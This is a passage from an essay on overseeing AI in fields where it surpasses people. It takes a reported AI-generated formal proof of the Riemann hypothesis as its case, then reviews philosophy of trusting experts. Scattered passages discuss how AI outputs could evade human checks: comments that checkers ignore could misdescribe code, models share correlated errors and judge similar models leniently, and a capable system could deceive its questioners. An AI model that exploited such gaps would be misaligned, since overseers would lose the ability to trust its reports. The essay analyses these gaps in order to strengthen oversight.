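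TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people compiled the code independently and all obtained the same exported proof. They ran this export through several checking programs written in different languages. They used the export because Lean source files can run programs during compilation, and a malicious program might interfere with the test.

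*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. On 22 November, Lean's standard kernel was still rechecking the full export, but separately developed checkers had already accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

Maynard had said soon after the announcement that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof. He also warned about the specification gap, but it was small in this case, partly because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean requires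 functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an artificial value at 1.

A number theorist can compare this statement with the usual one herself. She also has to confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the standard one, which she can do using Mathlib's theorems connecting it to the familiar series. Nobody could have adjusted these definitions to suit Claude's proof. The people who checked the proof relied on conventional software, their own computers and their reading of a short statement, and did not need Claude.

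Vítězslav Kala of Charles University in Prague said in ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* that the proof could be verified so quickly only because Alpöge had released a formal version. With an ordinary manuscript, people would have had to understand the argument to check it, which could have taken years.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

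On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof. One had about 76,000 lines. The other had about 300,000 and was written to be easier to read. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the new code proves the same five main theorems as the original and has passed independent checks.

A reader who spent 30 seconds on each line and worked 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need 145,000 hours, or about 72 years, to read the 17.4 million lines of the original. She would need 15 months for the readable version and about 16 weeks for the shortest one.

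Many lines probably take more than thirty seconds to read, especially in the shortest version, where each line may contain more steps. A person can also read a line of code without learning why it is there.

Claude wrote both the shorter code and the accompanying explanations, according to heise online's *Riemann hypothesis*. This hardly affects whether people can trust the code, which has passed the checkers. But the checkers ignore comments, so Claude could misdescribe the purpose of a step and the code would still pass. Including comments and blank lines, the two versions have about 113,000 and 477,000 lines. Roughly a third of each is blank lines and comments, and only a knowledgeable reader can check the comments.

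### The explanations that followed

Other mathematicians began explaining the proof in ordinary language almost immediately. Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb recalls in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten accounts appeared within 24 hours. They covered only the most accessible 15 to 20% of the proof. The hardest part was the precise construction of the "theta tower", an object that seems to contain the most valuable ideas.

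Rubinstein wrote a 15-step outline that connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be both highly divisible and small. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 10 seven times is at least ten million, so a whole number between zero and a million that is divisible by 10 seven times must be zero. Divisibility seems to play the role here that repeated zeros play in Stepanov's argument.

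Someone who studies Rubinstein's outline can learn the strategy, but needs the code or a longer text to see why each step holds. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. Within about ten days, Bartosz Naskręcki had prepared a 1,155-page version, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap had published a 1,687-page one. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent reader had yet reviewed either in full.

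Slijepčević's group produced another full account using its own AI platform, Aleph. Several dozen AI agents worked on the hardest part for four days, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost in the code. Slijepčević described this as more a feat of engineering than of mathematics. The group also reorganised the argument into a clearer logical structure, which mathematicians in Princeton, Paris and elsewhere have begun to use.

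A reader of the Zagreb text can in principle check every step herself. But the checkers tested only the code, so she has no guarantee that the AI agents translated it correctly. A mistake she finds in the text may come from the translation and not affect the proof. Even if an argument convinces her, she has to compare it with the code to know whether it is the one Lean accepted.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. The Italian news site MeteoWeb reports that she wrote it with help from ChatGPT. She proves that the hypothesis follows from a single inequality about a weighted sum over prime numbers. The inequality uses the sum's values only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It weights the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that each value stands in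 for the values in between.

The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so if one of them were off this line, there would be one to the right of it. Holtz shows that such a zero would make the sum rise high enough to break the inequality. If the inequality always holds, no such zero can exist.

Most of the difficulty lies in proving the inequality, which her note does not do. Someone who fully understands the note can explain why the inequality would settle the question, but has to rely on the Lean proof to know that the inequality holds and on a longer account to learn why. Holtz's use of ChatGPT matters little because a specialist can check her six pages line by line, but an AI's role matters much more in a 1,000-page text, since most readers will check only a fraction of it.

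In early December, Slijepčević said that mathematicians already understood the key elements well, and that a professional could read and check the entire proof, probably in several years. A professional who took three years would spend nearly five minutes on each of the 76,000 lines, ten times as long as in the calculation above.

### Whether Alpöge should have waited

Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should not have released the proof in this form. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł said the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all.

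Heidari and Mohseni's standard, that scientists should be able to answer for their work without AI, supports Conrad's complaint. Alpöge could not fully do this. When other mathematicians questioned him about the parts he had not mastered, he could refer them to code they already had.

Terence Tao took a milder view, saying that the proof would take time to digest but that there was at least a human author to consult. Alpöge could presumably explain the overall plan and the simplified problem that inspired it, which readers could not easily work out from 17 million lines. Maynard was more optimistic and expected the proof to give mathematicians great understanding.

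The speed of the response partly supports Alpöge's decision to publish. Many people began working on the proof at once and produced a usable outline and several full-length accounts within about two weeks. He might have needed much longer on his own. However, he could have shared the code privately with a few specialists and published it with a first explanation. Conrad's objection is therefore strongest against how Alpöge released the proof, and it does not weaken the reasons to believe the result.

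### Masullo's draft, written without AI

On the day Alpöge published his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of about 940 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Understanding AI reports that he had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. According to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026), he released it because of Alpöge's announcement and said it was not fit for submission.

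Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and without major gaps. ČT24 reported that experts were fairly sceptical of it. Nobody has translated the draft into Lean. *Riemannova hypotéza vyřešena*, a blog post by Mirek Olšák, describes it as far from precise enough for that.

In November, Masullo could presumably explain the purpose of every part of his draft, but readers could not yet be confident that it was correct. They could be confident in Alpöge's proof before anyone understood all of it. Length alone does not distinguish AI proofs from human ones, since Masullo's draft is nearly as long as Naskręcki's version of the AI proof.

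If Masullo's approach works, people could understand the hypothesis through a proof that did not come from AI. It would also raise doubts about whether the result was beyond unaided human experts, which the definition of a superhuman field requires, because one mathematician would have reached it in little more than a decade. If the draft contains an error that nobody can repair, the AI proof will remain the only one.

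### Older and newer computer-assisted proofs

The four-colour theorem is the best-known example of an important result that people have never proved without a computer. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions.

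A computer then took over 1,000 hours to check these arrangements, and found that in each case a four-colouring of a smaller map would give a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needed five colours therefore could not exist. In the 1990s, four other mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq, another proof checker. Fifty years after the original proof, nobody has found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand.

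People still depend on computers to prove the four-colour theorem, but not on AI. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves and knew exactly what they were asking the computer to do. People understood much less of the Riemann proof at first, because AI had supplied many of the ideas. But they may eventually understand it better than the four-colour proof, because much of its original length was unnecessary. Mathematicians have already removed more than 99% of the Riemann proof's code, whereas even the shortest proof of the four-colour theorem has hundreds of cases.

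In other AI results from 2026, people caught up faster. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, on two basic computing problems. One is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow about as fast as n² for a list of n numbers and n³ for a network of n points. The paper lowers these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

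An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. They could hardly have done this without a working understanding of the argument, unless AI also did most of the improving. By the switched-off test, their work is good evidence that they depended on AI only temporarily.

In early November the company Physical Superintelligence used another unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem concerns computers that answer a yes-or-no question by looking up parts of a large input. It implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one. The proof passed Lean's checks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported in his blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone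 through the proof and understood it.

Liu describes a similar sequence in geometry. Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript about geometric structures on the six-dimensional sphere, which an internal version of Claude had written under his direction. Another mathematician, Engel, then wrote a self-contained explanation, and Boris Alexeev formalised the proof in Lean. In that case people had a readable argument from the beginning, and the formal check came later.

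These examples suggest that people can usually come to understand an AI proof if it is short enough and specialists care about it. They don't establish that people will come to understand the Riemann proof, which is much longer than the geometry manuscript. However, there are already signs that it uses concepts people can grasp. Slijepčević found that some key steps rely on work by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, and Holtz needed only results that mathematicians had published before 20 November.

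### How far people depended on AI at each point

People depended on AI to find this proof, although Alpöge's knowledge and sense of direction seem to have been essential too. Nobody has to find it again, so that dependence is over for this result. But people may still need AI to extend the method. On 29 November Axiom Math, an AI company, announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions.

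People depended least on AI when checking the proof, which they did without Claude. The extension by Axiom Math needs more human judgement. It assumes three published theorems without proving them in Lean, so people have to confirm that the formal versions match the published statements.

People still depend on AI most to explain the proof. AI systems helped write every full-length account, and Holtz used one for her short note. Specialists will have shown that this dependence is temporary when they can construct the theta tower from their own notes, answer objections and adapt it to a new problem without asking an AI system. Some can probably do this already for parts of the argument, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for the whole proof. Alpöge expects much simpler versions soon, and Slijepčević believes that a short, elegant proof exists, perhaps one that completes an older attempt with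 an idea from the current proof.

AI also influenced which parts of the proof people saw. Claude helped decide what to remove from the original code and what to say about the rest, and the Zagreb agents helped decide how to organise it. Such choices can mislead readers even when every step is correct. For example, the original code did not mention Tadić or Muić, so until the Zagreb group recognised their ideas, a reader could have mistaken those ideas for Claude's.

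People chose the problem, however, and its fame ensured that many specialists would study the solution and compare several accounts of it. Most other results that AI produced that autumn attracted far less attention. Someone who wants to understand one of them may find only one explanation, written by the system that found the proof.

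## Judging an adviser one cannot follow

Sometimes an overseer can neither check an AI system's claim independently nor follow the reasons for it. According to the fourth premise of the argument, her reasons to accept the claim are then no better than her reasons to trust its source. People are in this position with doctors, engineers and accountants every day, and philosophers have studied how they can tell good advisers from bad ones.

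### Relying on other people's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig starts from things he believes without the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all, and in some cases he might never manage it. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he lacks the mathematical ability to assess the evidence for relativity.

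Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. If an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, then the layperson has a good reason to believe it too, even if she could not understand the expert's reasons. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more. He concludes that a layperson should usually defer to experts in their fields, because thinking everything through for herself would leave her with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

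Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined over two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the work alone, and many probably did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig's argument supports the fourth premise but makes it less alarming, since trusting a source can be the most rational thing to do. He adds that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and that bias matters less among experts because they can test a colleague's arguments and detect it. In a superhuman field, the chain may end with an AI system, and there may be no human experts who can detect any bias in its arguments.

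In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi disputes Hardwig's claim that the layperson herself has no evidence. Almassi seems right, because a reliable doctor's diagnosis is evidence of illness, much as a ringing smoke alarm is evidence of fire. But the layperson's evidence is still about the doctor, and it is worth little if the doctor was guessing.

Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI systems do not fit the account of trust that philosophers of science largely accept. On that account, scientists have to trust their collaborators, which is more than relying on them as one relies on a thermometer, and people can trust in this sense only agents whom others can hold accountable.

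Accountability gives experts a reason to be careful. A court can hold a developer responsible for an AI system's mistakes, which gives the developer some of the same incentive. But the developer's staff may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a particular answer is right.

### Two advisers who disagree

Hardwig later called a layperson's trust in experts at least partly blind. Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether it has to be. He considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe.

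Suppose a doctor asks two AI systems whether a new drug is safe to take with a blood thinner. One says yes and the other says no, and both cite liver simulations that she cannot follow. Goldman calls a statement in the experts' field "esoteric" if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if the layperson can tell. For this doctor, a claim about how strongly the drug binds to an enzyme is esoteric, but a claim that a certain journal published a trial of the combination is exoteric, because she can look it up.

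The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

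Only specialists in the field can judge most of the premises in an expert's argument, so the doctor can rarely assess the argument itself. Goldman suggests she can still learn from how two experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He also treats quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, but a weak one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

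This evidence is much weaker with AI advisers. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is good, so the doctor will rarely see an objection go unanswered. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when a model displays its reasoning, users tend to see it as humanlike and superior, and defer to it. AI advisers also show less of the doubt that helps people judge one another. Eric Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) discusses an interview in which Terence Tao complains that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately.

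Training two systems to expose each other's mistakes in a debate might restore some of this evidence. The doctor can also check the statements that she can verify without specialist knowledge. For example, if a system cites a trial that does not exist, she can catch the error without knowing any enzyme chemistry.

Appraisals include degrees and licences, which Goldman treats as agreement among established experts that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for AI are exam results and outside evaluations. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs, and it works because people who can answer its questions can usually learn the rest. An AI system may have a very different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from a person's.

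In a superhuman field, the appraisers may also know less than the system they appraise. Schliesser argues that someone very skilled has to check AI answers at the research frontier, and that checking will become harder and more expensive as AI solves the easier problems. Machines could help with the checking, but they would be opaque too. He expects human expertise to become more valuable as a result.

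Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, but its developer does, and its training may have rewarded answers that pleased users. A human expert can declare a conflict of interest, but developers may not know that training has given a system a similar bias.

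The doctor can test for some biases more easily in an AI system than in a human expert, though. She can ask about the same drug in two separate conversations and change only the name of the manufacturer, whereas a human expert would remember the first conversation. If the AI system's answer reliably changes with the name, the name is influencing it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. People who know nothing about engines can see that a mechanic got their car running again. Repeated success is also unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines.

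AI systems are easier to test than human experts, because testers can ask a copy of the system thousands of questions with known answers. But the results apply only to the version tested, and developers often release new ones. For a rare combination of drugs, there may be hardly any cases with known answers to test the system on. Even a long record of correct answers helps a doctor judge an unchecked one only if the checked questions were similar enough to the doctor's own.

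### Three advisers who agree

The doctor might ask a third system, or ten more, and see whether they agree. Suppose she asks three systems that each answer yes-or-no questions like hers correctly 90% of the time.

If three advisers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, all three are right on 72.9% of questions (0.9³) and all three are wrong on 0.1% (0.1³). They therefore agree on 73% of questions, and when they agree they are right 99.9% of the time.

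Now suppose there is an even chance that all three share one source of error, for example because they learned from the same flawed database. If they do, they always give the same answer, which is right 90% of the time. Averaged over the two possibilities, all three are right on 81.45% of questions and all wrong on 5.05%. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 1 time in 17, compared with about 1 in 730 when their errors are known to be independent.

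Consulting more systems does not solve the problem:

| Number of advisers, all agreeing | Chance they are right if they err independently | Chance they are right if there is an even chance of a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

The last column falls after three advisers because unanimity is a sign of a shared source. A hundred independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would all agree on only about one question in 38,000. If a hundred agree, they almost certainly share a source, and their answer is no more reliable than one adviser's.

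Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He uses Bayes' theorem to work out how much a second opinion should count. Suppose adviser X has already endorsed a claim. If Y then endorses it too, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by

P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is false).

An independent adviser who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false (0.9/0.1). For a doctor who began with no view, one such adviser's endorsement gives odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is true, two give 81 to 1 and three give 729 to 1. An adviser who blindly follows another would repeat the endorsement whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds do not change.

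The ratio is also 1 if Y copies X only 80% of the time, provided Y is as likely to copy a false claim as a true one. So even if two AI systems sometimes disagree, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them. Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y has some chance of noticing when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y can rely on separate evidence, such as a different experiment, or examine X's reasons critically enough to reject bad ones.

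Developers train many AI systems on much the same text, and train some partly on the outputs of others, so there is good reason to suspect that these systems share errors. Shashwat Goel and colleagues tested for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeded the level expected by chance given the models' accuracy.

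For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 95%, they have covered 13.7 of the 18.7 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of about 0.73. (The researchers' measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.)

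Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. This is a problem for an overseer who uses one AI system to grade another, because the judge is likely to be most lenient towards the mistakes it would make itself.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answer options, independent random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

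Some of this overlap may have innocent causes. Certain wrong answers are tempting to people as well. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and the most accurate models will "err" together on those questions by giving the right answer. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied largely on multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about today's systems doing long research tasks. Still, they give an overseer no reason to treat systems from three companies as three independent opinions. The doctor would probably learn more from a laboratory test, or from a pharmacologist who had not consulted an AI system.

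### Cognitive islands

Goldman's better kinds of evidence work only if an outsider can at some point see who was right. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, examines fields where this is not possible. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise its experts, and if it is not linked to another field where non-experts have a test for expertise.

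Particle physics meets the first condition but not the second. Most people cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and mentions philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics as other candidates.

People would have little reason to think AI had surpassed them in a field unless some test had shown it, as when chess programs beat grandmasters or AI proofs pass proof checkers. A field that people *know* to be superhuman is therefore unlikely to be completely impossible for them to test, even though no human is expert enough to judge the best work in it.

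Tools can also give outsiders a way to test work in a field they don't understand. Nguyen gives number theory as an example of a field without such a test, because he could not tell a good proof from machine-made nonsense. Lean now provides one for formal proofs, although the specification gap remains.

Such tests may cover only part of a field. A spectator can see who won a game of Go but not whether a quiet early move was good. The test can also come too late. Nguyen cites Elijah Millgram's suggestion that the mortgage crash happened partly because outsiders found it so hard to check high-end finance. Nguyen calls such a near-island a "cognitive swamp". An AI system's advice on a 30-year economic policy could be similarly hard to check, because everyone could see the results only after the decision had been made.

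The fields that matter most for AI oversight are probably those where AI might surpass people without anyone being able to tell. For example, a person who disagreed with an AI system said to have superhuman moral judgement could not easily find out whether its judgement was better than theirs or simply wrong.

Nguyen argues that advice can be useful even on an island, because someone with partial expertise can recognise an adviser who is better than she is. He imagines having an academic supervisor who keeps challenging his views with new arguments. After thinking them through, he usually accepts that they are better than his own. A mathematician could come to respect an AI system in the same way if its objections to her work kept proving correct.

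But her own judgement has to be sound enough to recognise a better argument. Nguyen warns of "runaway echo chambers", in which people with mistaken views choose advisers who share the mistakes and so become more confident in them. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, because they are using the only judgement they have and nothing outside the field corrects it. AI could make the problem worse, because users can choose among many systems, and a system that adapts to its user may agree with her even if she didn't look for one that would.

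Nguyen also points out that people with opposing views on an island will not agree on who the experts are, so experts cannot settle their disputes. Governments could have the same difficulty with AI. Libertarians and socialists might each trust an AI economic adviser only if it mostly agreed with them, and there would be no test to show either side that it had chosen badly.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

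Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth about a subject and can help her find it. On some accounts, an authority must also have beliefs and be able to give its reasons. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). People know less than the system, cannot see how it reaches its answers and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities.

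If some AI systems are authorities, people need to know how much weight to give their judgements. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange considers extending this view to AI. The main argument for doing so is that someone who mixes her own judgement with that of a more reliable source will usually be less accurate than if she had adopted the source's judgement outright.

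Suppose an AI system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor, working independently, answers 80 correctly. On average they disagree on 23 questions, of which the system gets 19 right and the doctor 4. The doctor gets 80 right if she follows her own view whenever they disagree, and 95 if she always defers to the system.

She can do better than 95 only if she can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. If she overrides it in three of the 23 disagreements, and is right in two of them, she gets 96. Lange argues that people should treat an AI authority's answer as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

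- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees with it.
- The person has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

The last condition would apply if nobody had told the system that part of the patient's liver had been removed. The doctor could then tell it and ask again.

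Lange's account seems better than complete deference, but it demands a lot of the doctor. To apply the conditions, she has to know where the system is reliable, notice its repeated errors and recognise which facts matter. Lange hopes this will keep human experts in practice, but a doctor who defers in 97 cases out of 100 gets little practice at noticing the other three, and in a superhuman field she may not know which facts matter. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

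Other philosophers reject the idea of AI expertise. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models cannot deserve trust because they have no internal way to test, withdraw or defend a claim. The second argument applies less well to the systems of 2026, which can run a proof checker, find that a proof has failed and revise it.

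In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison of AI with experts against another critic. They say its purpose is to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is literally an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This seems useful for thinking about oversight, because people check instruments and experts differently. People calibrate a thermometer against known temperatures, but they ask a doctor to explain her reasoning. An overseer can check an AI system in both ways, even if philosophers never agree on whether it has beliefs.

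### Trust through questioning

Nick Chater and Simon Myers defend the second approach in an article for Warwick Business School. They point out that people cannot inspect one another's brains but still learn whom to trust by asking for reasons, raising objections and checking for consistency over time. They recommend treating AI systems the same way. A user could ask what the system would conclude if an assumption changed, or confront it with an earlier statement that contradicts its present answer.

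One objection is that an AI system's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer. Chater and Myers reply that this is often true of people too. Psychologists have found that people make up plausible explanations for their own choices without realising it. Chater and Myers argue that conversation still works because listeners test these explanations instead of just accepting them.

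The comparison is weaker for a superhuman field. When a friend explains a choice, the listener usually knows enough about such choices to spot a poor explanation, but the doctor who questions an AI system about liver enzymes may not. She can still notice contradictions. If the system says yes when she asks whether the combination is safe, and yes again when she later asks whether it is dangerous, at least one answer is wrong. She can also ask in many separate conversations, with different wordings, more times than any human expert would tolerate.

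Contradictions are stronger evidence that a system is unreliable than consistency is that it is reliable. A system that has learned a false fact will repeat it consistently, and a hundred conversations with copies of it don't provide a hundred independent opinions. It is also hard to tell why a system gives way to criticism, since it might do so to please the user. The doctor could raise an objection she knows is mistaken, then one she knows is sound, to see whether the system resists only the first.

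Such questioning requires a small change to the argument about oversight. The fourth premise is roughly correct, because a doctor who cannot test a claim has to rely on reasons to trust its source. But those reasons can include how the system responds to questions about that particular claim, as well as how developers built it and how it has performed in the past. She may therefore have good grounds to trust one of its answers more than another, so the fourth premise does not show that she must rely on the process alone.

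Chater and Myers admit that a sufficiently capable system could pass all these tests and still be unreliable or be deliberately deceiving its questioner. A more capable deceiver would presumably be more consistent and better at answering objections. If the doctor has reason to suspect deception, she needs evidence about how developers trained and tested the system, because more conversation will not help her much.

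## Trusting the process that produces the answers

When a doctor can't judge an AI system's answer, even after questioning the system, she has to rely on how developers built it and how it has performed. According to the argument about oversight, people have nothing else to rely on in a field where AI surpasses them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this option in 2025, when he asked whether people could safely leave AI safety research to AI. He separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its derivations, or she can find out who wrote it and how.

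Carlsmith points out that most real evaluation combines judging the content with weighing evidence about the process that produced it. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, so she looks for honest mistakes rather than tricks. She may have no such reason with an AI system, and would then have to examine the same paper more closely. Weak evidence about the process therefore makes the content harder to judge.

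People, in turn, learn about a process largely from outputs they can judge. Carlsmith treats evaluating the process as a question about generalisation, meaning how a system behaves on tasks unlike those in its training. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train a system on level one and test it on level two. Success is some evidence that training on problems people can grade carries over to problems they can't.

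### Computational reliabilism

Scientists already trust computations that nobody can follow step by step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this practice by adapting Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher can justifiably believe the result of a reliable simulation without following its steps.

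Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think science needs more than this, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why scientists put so much work into testing their simulations. A researcher who trusts a simulation should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They discuss four sources of such reasons:

- Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
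- Robustness analysis establishes whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of a technique records where it has worked and where it has failed.
- Experts know which assumptions are reasonable for the system under study.

Of these sources, Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation above expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. As an example of robustness analysis, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individuals in a detailed model of the country's population, while the other modelled groups of people and the travel between them. Agreement between such different models is evidence that a result does not come from a quirk of either one.

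Each of these methods must also be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is unreliable if its starting arrangement comes from a faulty random number generator. To trust the result, people therefore need what Durán and Formanek call a "retrospective reliability chain", in which they have reasons to trust each method they use to assess another. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

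*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and explains why accuracy is not enough. It discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning it would rank a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal" about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs.

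Durán still thinks nobody should believe the network when it labels someone a criminal. Whether a person counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these to the shape of a face. He therefore looks for three types of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: its technical performance, how well it incorporates scientific knowledge, and whether its results survive debate and replication in the research community. The second and third require people to know something about the subject. If AI is far ahead of everyone in a field, human experts may be unable to judge whether its concepts make sense, and the overseer then has to rely mostly on technical performance.

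### What 300 correct answers show

A record of correct answers is the easiest evidence to quantify. Suppose a hospital picks 300 of an AI system's answers about drugs at random, and pharmacologists find that all of them are right. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of getting 300 right answers would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 4.9%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen answers are all right, the error rate is below 3/*n* with the same confidence.

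A hospital that consulted the system 50,000 times a year could still receive up to 500 wrong answers. The pharmacologists would need about 30,000 checks without an error to show that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to show that it was below one in a million. A low error rate can also include a few disastrous mistakes. Durán, quoting Humphreys, calls these "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

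The calculation assumes that the pharmacologists notice every mistake. If they notice only one in ten, 300 clean checks mean that the mistakes they would notice occur in at most about 1% of answers, but mistakes of all kinds could occur in about 10%. In a field where AI surpasses people, it may be that nobody knows what share of the mistakes human checkers notice.

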